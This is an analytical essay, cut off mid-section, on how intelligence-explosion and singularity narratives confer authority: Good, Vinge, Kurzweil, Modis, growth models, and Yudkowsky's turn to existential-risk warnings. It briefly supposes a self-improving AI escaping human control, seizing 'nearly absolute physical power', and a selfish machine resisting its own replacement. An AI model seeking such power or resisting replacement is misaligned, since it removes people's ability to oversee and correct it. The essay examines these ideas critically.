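# Singularity and Intelligence-Explosion Narratives as Sources of Authority and Influence

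## What the intelligence explosion story says and what authority over the future means

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine ability caused by AI systems designing better AI systems, which design better ones in turn. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea and made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Many writers equate it with the technological singularity, a predicted point after which technical change is too fast or too deep for people today to foresee what follows.

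Academics largely ignored the idea for decades. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, regretted that most of the discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops. But in September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urged governments to make preparing for an intelligence explosion a priority. Its twenty-two authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

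The question of authority is why an audience believes the people who predict an intelligence explosion, and what those people gain from being believed. This is separate from whether an explosion will happen, which is a question about machines and research.

### Good's argument

Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, opened the paper by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. His argument for the explosion is only three sentences long.

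The intelligence explosion story begins with the definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because the definition covers all intellectual activities, a machine that beat everyone at chess and algebra but could not run a laboratory would not qualify.

The next premise is that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines. Chalmers adds a step that Good left implicit: if people designed the first such machine, and it is better at design than they are, then it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each later machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

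Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had already written in 1959 that the result might be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good (1962) added that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. His argument therefore included a view about who should be in charge from the start.

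People who quote the passage often leave out the condition. Chalmers ends his quotation just before it, although he later discusses at length how to make a good outcome more likely. Vernor Vinge includes it in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, but objects that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Without the condition, the sentence reads as a promise, although Good's claim depends on controlling the machine, which he did not show how to do.

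Being able to build a better machine also doesn't guarantee that one will be built. Chalmers allows for this by adding "absent defeaters" to each premise, where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. Good had considered one such defeater in 1962, that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for instance by growing larger.

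The word "singularity" has an older source. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a 1958 memoir of the mathematician, Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. The recollection is one sentence long and doesn't mention machines that design machines, so it is a precedent for the word and the mood but hardly for the intelligence explosion argument.

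### Why the conclusion depends on returns to intelligence

Good's premises leave out a quantity: how much extra progress a given gain in intelligence buys. A simple model makes the omission visible. Let I be the ability of AI systems and t be time, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on the ability already reached:

dI/dt = k·I^p

In the equation dI/dt = kI^p, k only sets the units, and the exponent p measures the returns to intelligence. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes this equation as the standard starting point for models, though he writes r for the exponent. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, dividing both sides by I^p and integrating gives (1 + t/2)^2 for p = 0.5, the exponential e^t for p = 1, and 1/(1 − t) for p = 2.

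| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

When p = 0.5, systems that are four times as able improve only twice as fast in absolute terms, so each doubling of ability takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. AI research never stops, but its problems grow harder more quickly than its researchers improve, so the percentage gains shrink each year.

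When p = 1, the two effects balance, so every doubling takes the same time however capable the systems have become. Research would advance at a constant percentage rate, possibly a very fast one, with no take-off.

When p = 2, doubling ability quadruples the rate of improvement, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If one doubling took a year, the next would take six months and the one after that three. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, and the curve goes to infinity at t = 1.

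In all three cases better machines design better machines, as Good supposed, but only the third looks like what he described. His "unquestionably" therefore depends on a premise about p that he did not argue for.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects ability to become infinite, and treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before that date. He also shows that infinity is harder to reach than the equation suggests, because real improvement comes in rounds that take time. If that time cannot fall towards zero, ability stays finite at every date, no matter how large the gain per round. According to Chan and colleagues, a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, can currently last three months or more. Growth could still be faster than exponential even if rounds have a minimum length. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold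 speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year, with all the dangers that brings.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of the explosion have not justified their growth assumptions. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find. New drug approvals in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put in far more labour and capital while its research productivity fell eighteenfold.

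Chan and colleagues accept this evidence. They argue that more researchers kept Moore's law going, and that in an explosion the researchers would be AI systems, whose effective number grows as the systems improve. In their model, λ measures how much progress extra research labour yields, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the notation used above, p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. They call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. For three areas of AI research, they cite central estimates of this ratio between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. On the average figures (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01), each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

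That calculation assumes that AI has taken over all of AI research and that nothing else gets in the way. The estimates are imprecise, with 90% ranges that extend below 1 for two of the three areas. They also come from years in which computing power grew quickly, which Chan and colleagues concede could have inflated them. One possible obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a constraint from tasks that only humans can do. In its model, better technology raises research capacity only as strongly as the weaker of two effects allows: the growth of effective computing power and the shrinking of the human-only share of the work.

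Thorstad asked for evidence on growth, and some now exists. It makes an explosion after full automation a serious possibility but does not firmly establish that p is above 1. How much AI research is already automated is a separate question that requires its own measurements.

### Five terms that speakers mix up

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process of AI improving AI. In the full sense, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. An intelligence explosion is one possible result, but if p is below 1, RSI proceeds without causing one.

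Ord uses RSI more broadly, to include cases in which humans still do almost all the work. In that sense, "recursive self-improvement has begun" could be true of a company whose engineers use AI to write code, but a listener who has Good's argument in mind will understand it as a much larger claim.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are levels of ability. AGI usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do, but definitions differ, and the differences have mattered a good deal in some commercial and political disputes. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Chalmers suggests a threshold as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. AI could reach either level gradually, without an intelligence explosion.

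"Singularity" is the loosest of the five terms. Chalmers finds three senses in use. In the loose sense, ever faster change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. He uses the word in a sense between these two, to mean Good's explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the word, worked instead from long-run curves of technical progress. Chan and colleagues leave the term out of their definition of an explosion, which is an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. That claim is far weaker than one about infinity and easier to test.

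### Authority, expertise and influence

The German sociologist Max Weber argued that people obey commands without being forced to because they regard some rulers as legitimate. He distinguished three grounds for legitimacy. Traditional authority rests on custom, as when subjects obey a hereditary monarch because their parents did. Charismatic authority rests on followers' belief that a particular person has extraordinary gifts; Weber's examples included prophets and war heroes. Legal-rational authority rests on rules and offices, so people pay what a tax inspector demands whatever they think of the inspector.

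Charisma is the kind of authority closest to prediction, and Weber thought it unstable. The leader has to keep supplying proofs, and followers may leave after a run of failures. Charismatic authority lasts longer if it passes into a more stable institution, such as a church, a school or an office with its own rules of succession.

Experts fit none of the three kinds neatly, because an expert need not command anybody. People defer to a structural engineer about a bridge because they think the engineer knows more about it than they do. They can check this indirectly by looking at the engineer's training and earlier bridges, and at whether other engineers agree. Deference is reasonable to the extent that these checks support it. A reader who cannot judge the estimates of λ and β in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* may sensibly give some weight to who wrote it.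 But knowing how to build neural networks is different from knowing how research productivity changes over time, and some of the authors work for companies with a stake in the answer. A philosopher who doubts the explosion is also arguing partly outside his own field.

Influence is broader than authority. Anyone who changes what other people do has influence, whether through argument, money, threats or connections, as when a firm pays for a lobbying campaign and gets a tax changed. A speaker has authority only when the audience treats their word as a reason in itself. For example, a central banker whose remark about inflation moves wages and prices has authority, at least on that subject.

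A firm can seek favourable rules by lobbying officials or by winning their deference. Officials defer when they adopt an industry's account of a danger because nobody else seems competent to give one. Either route can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they ought to restrain. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, are well placed to win deference because much of the relevant evidence exists only inside them.

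Authority over the future means being widely accepted as someone entitled to say what is coming and what must be done about it. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a study of essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Barkett (2026) argues that the same claim would not carry such weight if it came from an anonymous blogger. If so, the difference comes from the speaker's position. But Barkett studies texts, and acknowledges that this cannot establish how audiences received them. Showing that someone has authority requires evidence that others, such as officials, investors or voters, acted on that person's word.

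### Why claims about the future are hard to check

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a professor of electrical engineering, and two colleagues fitted a curve to about two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve was close to the p = 2 case, with a typical error of about 7%. It reached infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Time magazine wrote that von Foerster worked from "earnest and scholarly equations", unlike a mystic who has had a revelation. Thorstad uses the episode as a warning and cites United Nations projections that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

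Readers in 1960 could compare the forecast with the past, which it fitted very well, but not with its outcome. They could also look at the author's title and the mathematics, which were genuine but had little bearing on whether birth rates would fall.

A good forecasting record is a better guide, but it does not always carry over to later forecasts. Ulam says that most of von Neumann's forecasts about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately, and he was wrong. Ulam suspected that his view of events was too purely rational, perhaps because of game theory's influence.

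An intelligence explosion is hard to identify from measurements because many different curves look alike over a short stretch. Ord gives the example of a measure of ability that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. It looks as if the measure will become infinite within a finite time, but it never would if the pattern continued. He shows that in general, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. He thinks they should still count as evidence.

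The same results can also be correctly described as either steady or explosive, depending on the scale. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

In 1965, Good called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would exist within the twentieth century. The century ended thirty-five years later without one, though a missed date does not strictly refute a probability. Anyone deciding in 1965 whether to fund such a machine could not wait that long. Decisions of this kind depend on trust in the forecaster because people must make them before the outcome is known.

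A forecast may also change what happens. If a warning leads governments to stop a dangerous line of research, the danger does not arrive, and it becomes hard to tell whether the warning prevented it or was mistaken. A confident promise can also attract the money and people that make it come true.

### Four concepts for studying promises

The sociology of expectations studies how promises and forecasts about a technology shape investment, work and rules in the present. Harro van Lente's 1993 work and a 2006 article by Mads Borup and colleagues are standard references. In Barkett's summary, a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to be fulfilled. Moore's law is a familiar example. Chip makers and their suppliers turned an observation about past progress into a timetable and spent heavily to keep to it.

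A sociotechnical imaginary is a society's shared, publicly performed picture of the future it hopes to reach through science and technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. In the American imaginary, the state's main role was to contain a dangerous technology, while in the South Korean one, nuclear power stood for national development.

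Stephen Hilgartner's term "vanguard vision" describes an earlier stage, when a small group close to a technology proposes a picture of the future that the wider public has not yet accepted. His case was synthetic biology, whose pioneers spoke of assembling living things from standard parts, as engineers assemble machines. Few people outside the field had a view on this at the time.

Performativity is the ability of a statement or model to help cause or prevent what it describes. Donald MacKenzie studied the formula for pricing stock options that Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published in 1973. Traders in Chicago began to use prices calculated from the formula, and market prices moved closer to it. After the 1987 crash, market prices moved away from it again, and MacKenzie argued that use of the formula may have contributed to the crash.

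## Ray Kurzweil and the argument from exponential curves

Good's argument included no way to estimate when an intelligence explosion would happen. Vernor Vinge, in a short 1993 paper, and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated dates for it from the steady improvement of computer hardware. Kurzweil also built a general theory of technical progress around this trend.

### Vinge's paper for a NASA symposium

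Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In March 1993 he spoke at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. Because AI enthusiasts had been promising something similar for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

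He saw four routes: a computer that wakes up, a network that wakes up, people joined closely to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he based his date mainly on the hardware trend. He thought governments could not stop the process, because automation brings such large military and economic advantages that any country banning it would let another develop the technology first.

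Vinge also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he wrote, engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, which it did not. In 2007 he gave a talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", which his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists beside the original paper.

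Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* calls Vinge a "double threat", a computer scientist who was also an acclaimed novelist, and describes his paper as a mix of science fiction and secular prophecy. His academic post made him a natural speaker at a technical symposium. Drawing on his background in fiction, he also reported that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully now met "an opaque wall across the future", but this is evidence of what novelists could imagine and has little bearing on what machines would do by 2030. NASA's sponsorship of the symposium was not an endorsement of the forecast, but the forecast remained associated with the agency. When Kurzweil introduced the paper to his own readers eight years later, he mentioned that Vinge had presented it at a NASA symposium.

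### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil was a successful inventor before he became a forecaster. According to the biographical note to his *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, his teams built an early reading machine for printed text, the first text-to-speech synthesiser and the first commercial speech-recognition system with a large vocabulary. In a talk published by Edge, he said he began studying technology trends because most inventors fail through bad timing. His success in business is therefore some evidence that he could forecast a few years ahead.

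In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that an evolutionary process progresses exponentially because it uses the products of each stage to create the next. He added that the growth rate itself rises because success attracts more resources. He applied this argument to both biology and technology, and concluded that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

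He had two kinds of evidence. The first was a series of milestones, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, that arrive at ever shorter intervals. The second was a graph of 49 well-known calculators and computers, which showed how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. On a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Kurzweil's points curved upwards. By his account, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula, where C is calculations per second per $1,000 and t is the year:

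C = 10^(6 × 3.4^((t − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent itself grows exponentially. The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2045. This growth is faster than the p = 1 case in the previous section, but unlike the cases with p above 1, it never reaches infinity. Kurzweil acknowledged that growth would stay finite and would only look like a break to people living through it.

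To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. For ten billion brains, the total is 2 × 10^26 calculations per second. The first row of the table below gives his dates, and the other two show how those dates change if the doubling time stops shrinking in 2000.

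| Growth after 2000 | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys all human brains |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2023 | 2049 |
| Doubling every 1.2 years (the formula's rate in 2000) | 2028 | 2068 |
| Doubling every 2 years (his rate for 1950–1966) | 2046 | 2112 |

Kurzweil was right that the brain estimate matters little, since an error by a factor of a hundred moves the first date by only about six years. The shape of the curve matters far more, especially for the later date.

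In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing capacity to 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. He expected brain scans to yield a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, and predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. For 2045, he assumed that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That spending would buy 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains combined. He chose 2045 as the date of the Singularity because a billionfold increase seemed to him profound enough to deserve the name, not because the curve changes that year.

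Kurzweil's claim about 2029 has since become broader. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as saying that AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do", which is much more than holding a conversation. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept both dates but drew on the success of large neural networks, where he had earlier relied on brain scanning.

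### Milestones and S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had collected the milestones that Kurzweil used at the start of the 2005 book. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) said they could not support Kurzweil's argument. One of his fourteen lists had come without dates, so he had added them himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and some entries came from a biology professor's class assignment on the internet. Kurzweil cited fifteen independent sources, but the fifteenth, which he had added, was an average of thirteen of the others.

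The acceleration might also come from the way people choose milestones. Recent events are easier to remember and seem more important, so any list will tend to cluster near the present. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, recalls someone telling him that Facebook belonged on the list because it mattered as much as the internet. This objection seriously weakens the milestone graph as evidence of acceleration. It applies much less to the computer graph, because a machine's speed and price don't depend on anyone's memory, although Kurzweil did choose which 49 machines to plot.

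Modis's central objection is that all natural growth follows an S-curve. In the standard version, the logistic curve, a quantity X grows towards a ceiling M:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

While X is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of M, and then slows toward zero.

Kurzweil acknowledged in 2001 that each technology follows an S-curve, but argued that a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit. Relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend. Modis replied that a chain of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which has a ceiling too. Kurzweil accepts that there is an ultimate ceiling but does not expect growth to reach it this century. They therefore disagree about how high the ceiling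 is, and the early part of a curve gives very little information about that.

Modis tried to estimate it anyway. In 2012 he concluded from the histories of American oil production, world population and Moore's law that a quantity grows by a factor of at most 14 after its growth begins to look explosive. In 2006 he had allowed a factor of up to 100. Modis himself stresses that the choice of starting point is subjective, because an exponential curve has no distinct bend and the place where it seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the graph. Some of his own ceilings have proved too low. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had reached its limit at 72% of Americans and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union, but it later passed 90% in both places.

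Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's S-curve also imply different dates for future milestones. When Modis fitted an exponential to his data, the next three milestones fell in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change by about 2023. An S-curve put the next one in 2033. Twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three had appeared, and suggested that the one due around 2033 might include advances in AI. This counts against extending the exponential milestone curve, though Modis was judging his own forecast and someone else might have counted deep learning as a milestone. It doesn't affect Kurzweil's 2045 date, which comes from the computer curve.

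The magazine editor Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the explosion on an exponential curve appears to be just ahead wherever the observer stands. Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that he meant something like the horizon of a black hole, past which it is hard to see, and not a point of infinity. His arithmetic for 2045 is a better answer than this metaphor, because a billion times the capacity of all human brains is a fixed amount wherever the observer stands on the curve.

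### Paul Allen and the complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because software would hold AI back. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain scientifically, copying brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding would come too slowly because neuroscientists find the brain more complicated the more they learn about it, which Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. Copying would fail because a scan does not show how the parts behave. AI research seemed far from building an equivalent from scratch and was not speeding up.

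In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, which Kurzweil had written to answer such objections. On the brain's complexity, Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* quotes him as saying that the brain's design fits into about 50 million bytes once the genome is compressed, "a level of complexity we can handle". But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and the genome works only inside a living embryo, whose brain then learns for years.

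AI Impacts thought that Allen had offered too few measurements to judge his claims about the pace of research. Since then, the branch he treated as hopeless has made the most progress. Engineers built today's AI systems by training large neural networks on vast amounts of text and other data, without first understanding or copying the brain.

That is awkward for Kurzweil too. In 2001 he called reverse-engineering the brain the "most compelling scenario" and expected robots the size of blood cells to scan brains from the inside by 2030. But he also suggested training massively parallel neural networks and having computers read all the world's literature, which he thought would become possible in the 2010s. This is close to how language models learn.

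### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often points to his past predictions as a reason to trust his later ones. In a 2010 report, *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he graded 147 forecasts for 2009, most of them from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The widely repeated figure of 86% combines the first two groups, and the entirely correct forecasts alone make up 78%.

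Independent graders were much harsher. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the 1999 book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Roughly two-fifths of the ratings were true or weakly true, and slightly more were false or weakly false. When he repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 forecasts, more than half of the ratings were simply false, and only about a quarter were true or weakly true.

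The gap comes partly from how graders treat compound forecasts. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear, glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina, these displays would provide full-immersion virtual reality, and everyone would have constant, fast wireless internet. Wireless internet did spread quickly, but retinal displays remained rare. One grader could call this a partial success, and another could count three failures out of four. Neither percentage accounts for how hard the predictions were, and anyone can score well by predicting what is already under way. The volunteers chose to take part and had their own biases, but they had less at stake than Kurzweil did. Their ratings also suggest that his predictions were much less accurate twenty years ahead than ten. He had already made the 2029 forecast in 1999,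 thirty years ahead.

Even so, 2029 looks much more reasonable in late 2026 than it did when he chose it. AI systems can complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for generations. If the forecast means human-level performance across most intellectual work, it may be about right or even a little late. But "everything that any human being can do" also covers nursing a patient or repairing an old house, and success in mathematics doesn't settle whether machines will be able to do those jobs. Kurzweil has at least accepted a strict test of machine intelligence. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate.

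If Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 proves correct, he will deserve credit for taking the growth of computing seriously when many experts did not. That would not confirm a law that extends from the first cells to the end of the century. It would also lend little support to his prediction for 2045, which requires the doubling time to keep shrinking for another sixteen years.

### From a forecast to a school and a job at Google

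Kurzweil's 2005 book invited readers to think of themselves as "singularitarians", people who understand the singularity and have considered what it means for their own lives. Activists who wanted to bring about the singularity already used the word. Hundreds of them attended the 2011 Singularity Summit in New York, according to Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*. A reporter for The New Atlantis who watched Kurzweil at the 2009 summit noted that he responded to common misconceptions but not to the best critics, and that the audience loved it.

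In 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, set up Singularity University, which opened the following year at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. It awarded no degrees. Google, Cisco, Nokia and Autodesk were among its early corporate backers. A place on the ten-week summer course cost $25,000, and executives paid more than $10,000 for about a week. The university later became a for-profit company. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Google had ended a grant of about $1.5 million a year. It also described allegations of sexual assault by a teacher and theft by an executive.

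The fees show that people would pay to hear about fast-moving technology from an organisation called Singularity University, but not that they believed Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045. Some of the staff did not believe it. Popular Science noted that the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam lectured there while publicly criticising the singularity.

Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012 to work on machine learning and language. His earlier work on speech and text recognition was enough reason to hire him, so the appointment does not necessarily mean that the company accepted the dates he predicted, but it still added to his standing as a forecaster. When Popular Science introduced his forecast for 2029, it identified him as a futurist, an author and a "recent Google hire".

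### Is it a religion?

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec for *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), and did fieldwork at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute and in the virtual world Second Life. He found a pattern familiar from ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses: a flawed present, a coming transformation, and a new world in which the saved have better bodies. He also argued that such promises help robotics and AI researchers win prestige and funding, a claim that would hold even if the promises came true.

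The anthropologist Abou Farman spent time with American cryonicists, life-extension researchers and singularitarians for *On Not Dying* (2020). He disagrees that they practise a disguised religion. In his account, secular culture took away the afterlife and left death without meaning, and his subjects respond with secular tools, treating the mind as information that technology might preserve. Kurzweil fits this description well. *Machines of Loving Grace* connects his hopes to his father's early death. In *Appendix L*, Bess places him beside the philosophers Hegel and Teilhard de Chardin, whose grand narratives also made past suffering part of a story that ends well.

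These studies help explain why the forecast attracts people and why they might keep believing it after a missed date. Thelot (2026) goes further in *The AI Apocalypse*, listing six stages of a typical end-of-the-world story, including prophecy, tribulation, rescue and utopia, and matching each to a stage in current warnings about AI. He concludes that the warnings should matter less to policymakers and are more interesting as signs of ancient anxieties.

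The conclusion does not follow. Thelot's own example of a secular version is an asteroid that scientists divert at the last moment. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and astronomers who warned of one would fit his pattern. A government would have to check the asteroid's orbit to decide whether to believe them.

Popular Science looked for technical evidence before calling the singularity a faith. It pointed to missed deadlines, such as Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do, and to Naam's remark that engineers were only building better specialised systems. The missed deadlines are still a good reason to distrust confident predictions of dates. Naam's remark was fair in the early 2010s, but a single AI model can now write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation.

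## Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and the argument for existential risk

Kurzweil expected the singularity to turn out well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who began with similar hopes, came to believe that an intelligence explosion would probably kill everyone unless people first worked out how to control the machine. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the argument a scholarly form. Both call the danger an existential risk, meaning a threat of human extinction or of a permanently ruined future. The idea circulated on a few mailing lists in 2000, and a British prime minister raised it in a speech in 2023.

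### A seed AI by 2010

Yudkowsky never went to college, according to Scientific American. He wrote for the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped technology would overcome ageing, death and other human limits. On 1 January 2000, aged twenty, Yudkowsky (2000) told the list that he had a plan for reaching the Singularity, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed a new institution to carry it out. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. When a list member asked whether the institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky (2000) answered "Neither" and said they were there "to build the superintelligence".

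The means was to be a seed AI, a program that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human help. It starts with modest abilities, but each rewrite makes it a slightly better programmer, so the next rewrite is better still. Good's machine had to surpass people at every intellectual activity before the explosion began, whereas Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, advised designers to assume that a program could begin improving itself without general intelligence and then reach superintelligence in weeks or hours.

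He defended this assumption with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The engineer's rule is sensible, but it is not evidence that traffic will be that heavy. Yudkowsky added that he did consider an extremely fast take-off the most likely outcome, and referred readers to his other writings for the reasons.

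Yudkowsky also argued that the stakes should count as well as the odds. On strict arithmetic, a 0.1% chance of an AI that affects billions of people deserves as much weight as the certainty of one that controls traffic for a few million. He did not accept the strict arithmetic, but he thought the general point was right. This form of argument helps someone seeking an audience, because listeners need only accept that a huge disaster is possible to conclude that it deserves their attention.

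Yudkowsky wrote that the first self-improving machine would have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and that a friendly one would use that power to guide humanity safely through the Singularity. It might then leave behind a "Sysop", an operating system for all the matter in human space, which would make it physically impossible to harm anyone without their consent. Good had wanted the United Nations to control his machine, but in Yudkowsky's scenario no government controls it, and much depends on the programmers who build it first.

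### From building the machine to warning about it

The founders worried early on about a machine with bad goals. In October 2000 Atkins (2000) told the Extropians that when Yudkowsky spoke of the Singularity he meant a friendly one. But the founders had started out believing that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. The institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, says in its history that its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

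Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates his change of mind to late 2002. He saw that his 1997 designs would have killed everyone if they had worked at all. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed without complete knowledge, but he now understood that a good argument for taking a risk does not prevent the harm. He decided not to proceed until he knew positively that doing so was safe.

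Yudkowsky's essay is unusually frank about status. He wrote that people who wanted to build AGI got credit for working code, or at least for saying they were ready to write some once they had funding, and that anyone who admitted to not being ready lost standing at once. His change of mind therefore probably lowered his standing among the people he most wanted to impress, which is modest evidence that he was sincere. It later helped him with a wider audience, because he could speak as someone who had found the danger in his own plans.

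Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. He wrote that a small group taking on a harder version of the problem while allowing itself fewer methods is unlikely to finish first, and that if it doesn't, its work will probably not affect the future. He thought it better to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". Yudkowsky answered that the people who warned him about losing the race hadn't understood even the basic problems he had already worked out.

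That disagreement still divides MIRI from the AI companies. Legg's position makes sense if the leading developer will be able to make its system safe while others are close behind. Yudkowsky's makes sense if nobody knows how to do that and if somebody can persuade or force the other developers to wait. People who accept everything Good said about an intelligence explosion can still disagree about these conditions.

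### The Singularity Summits and DeepMind's first investor

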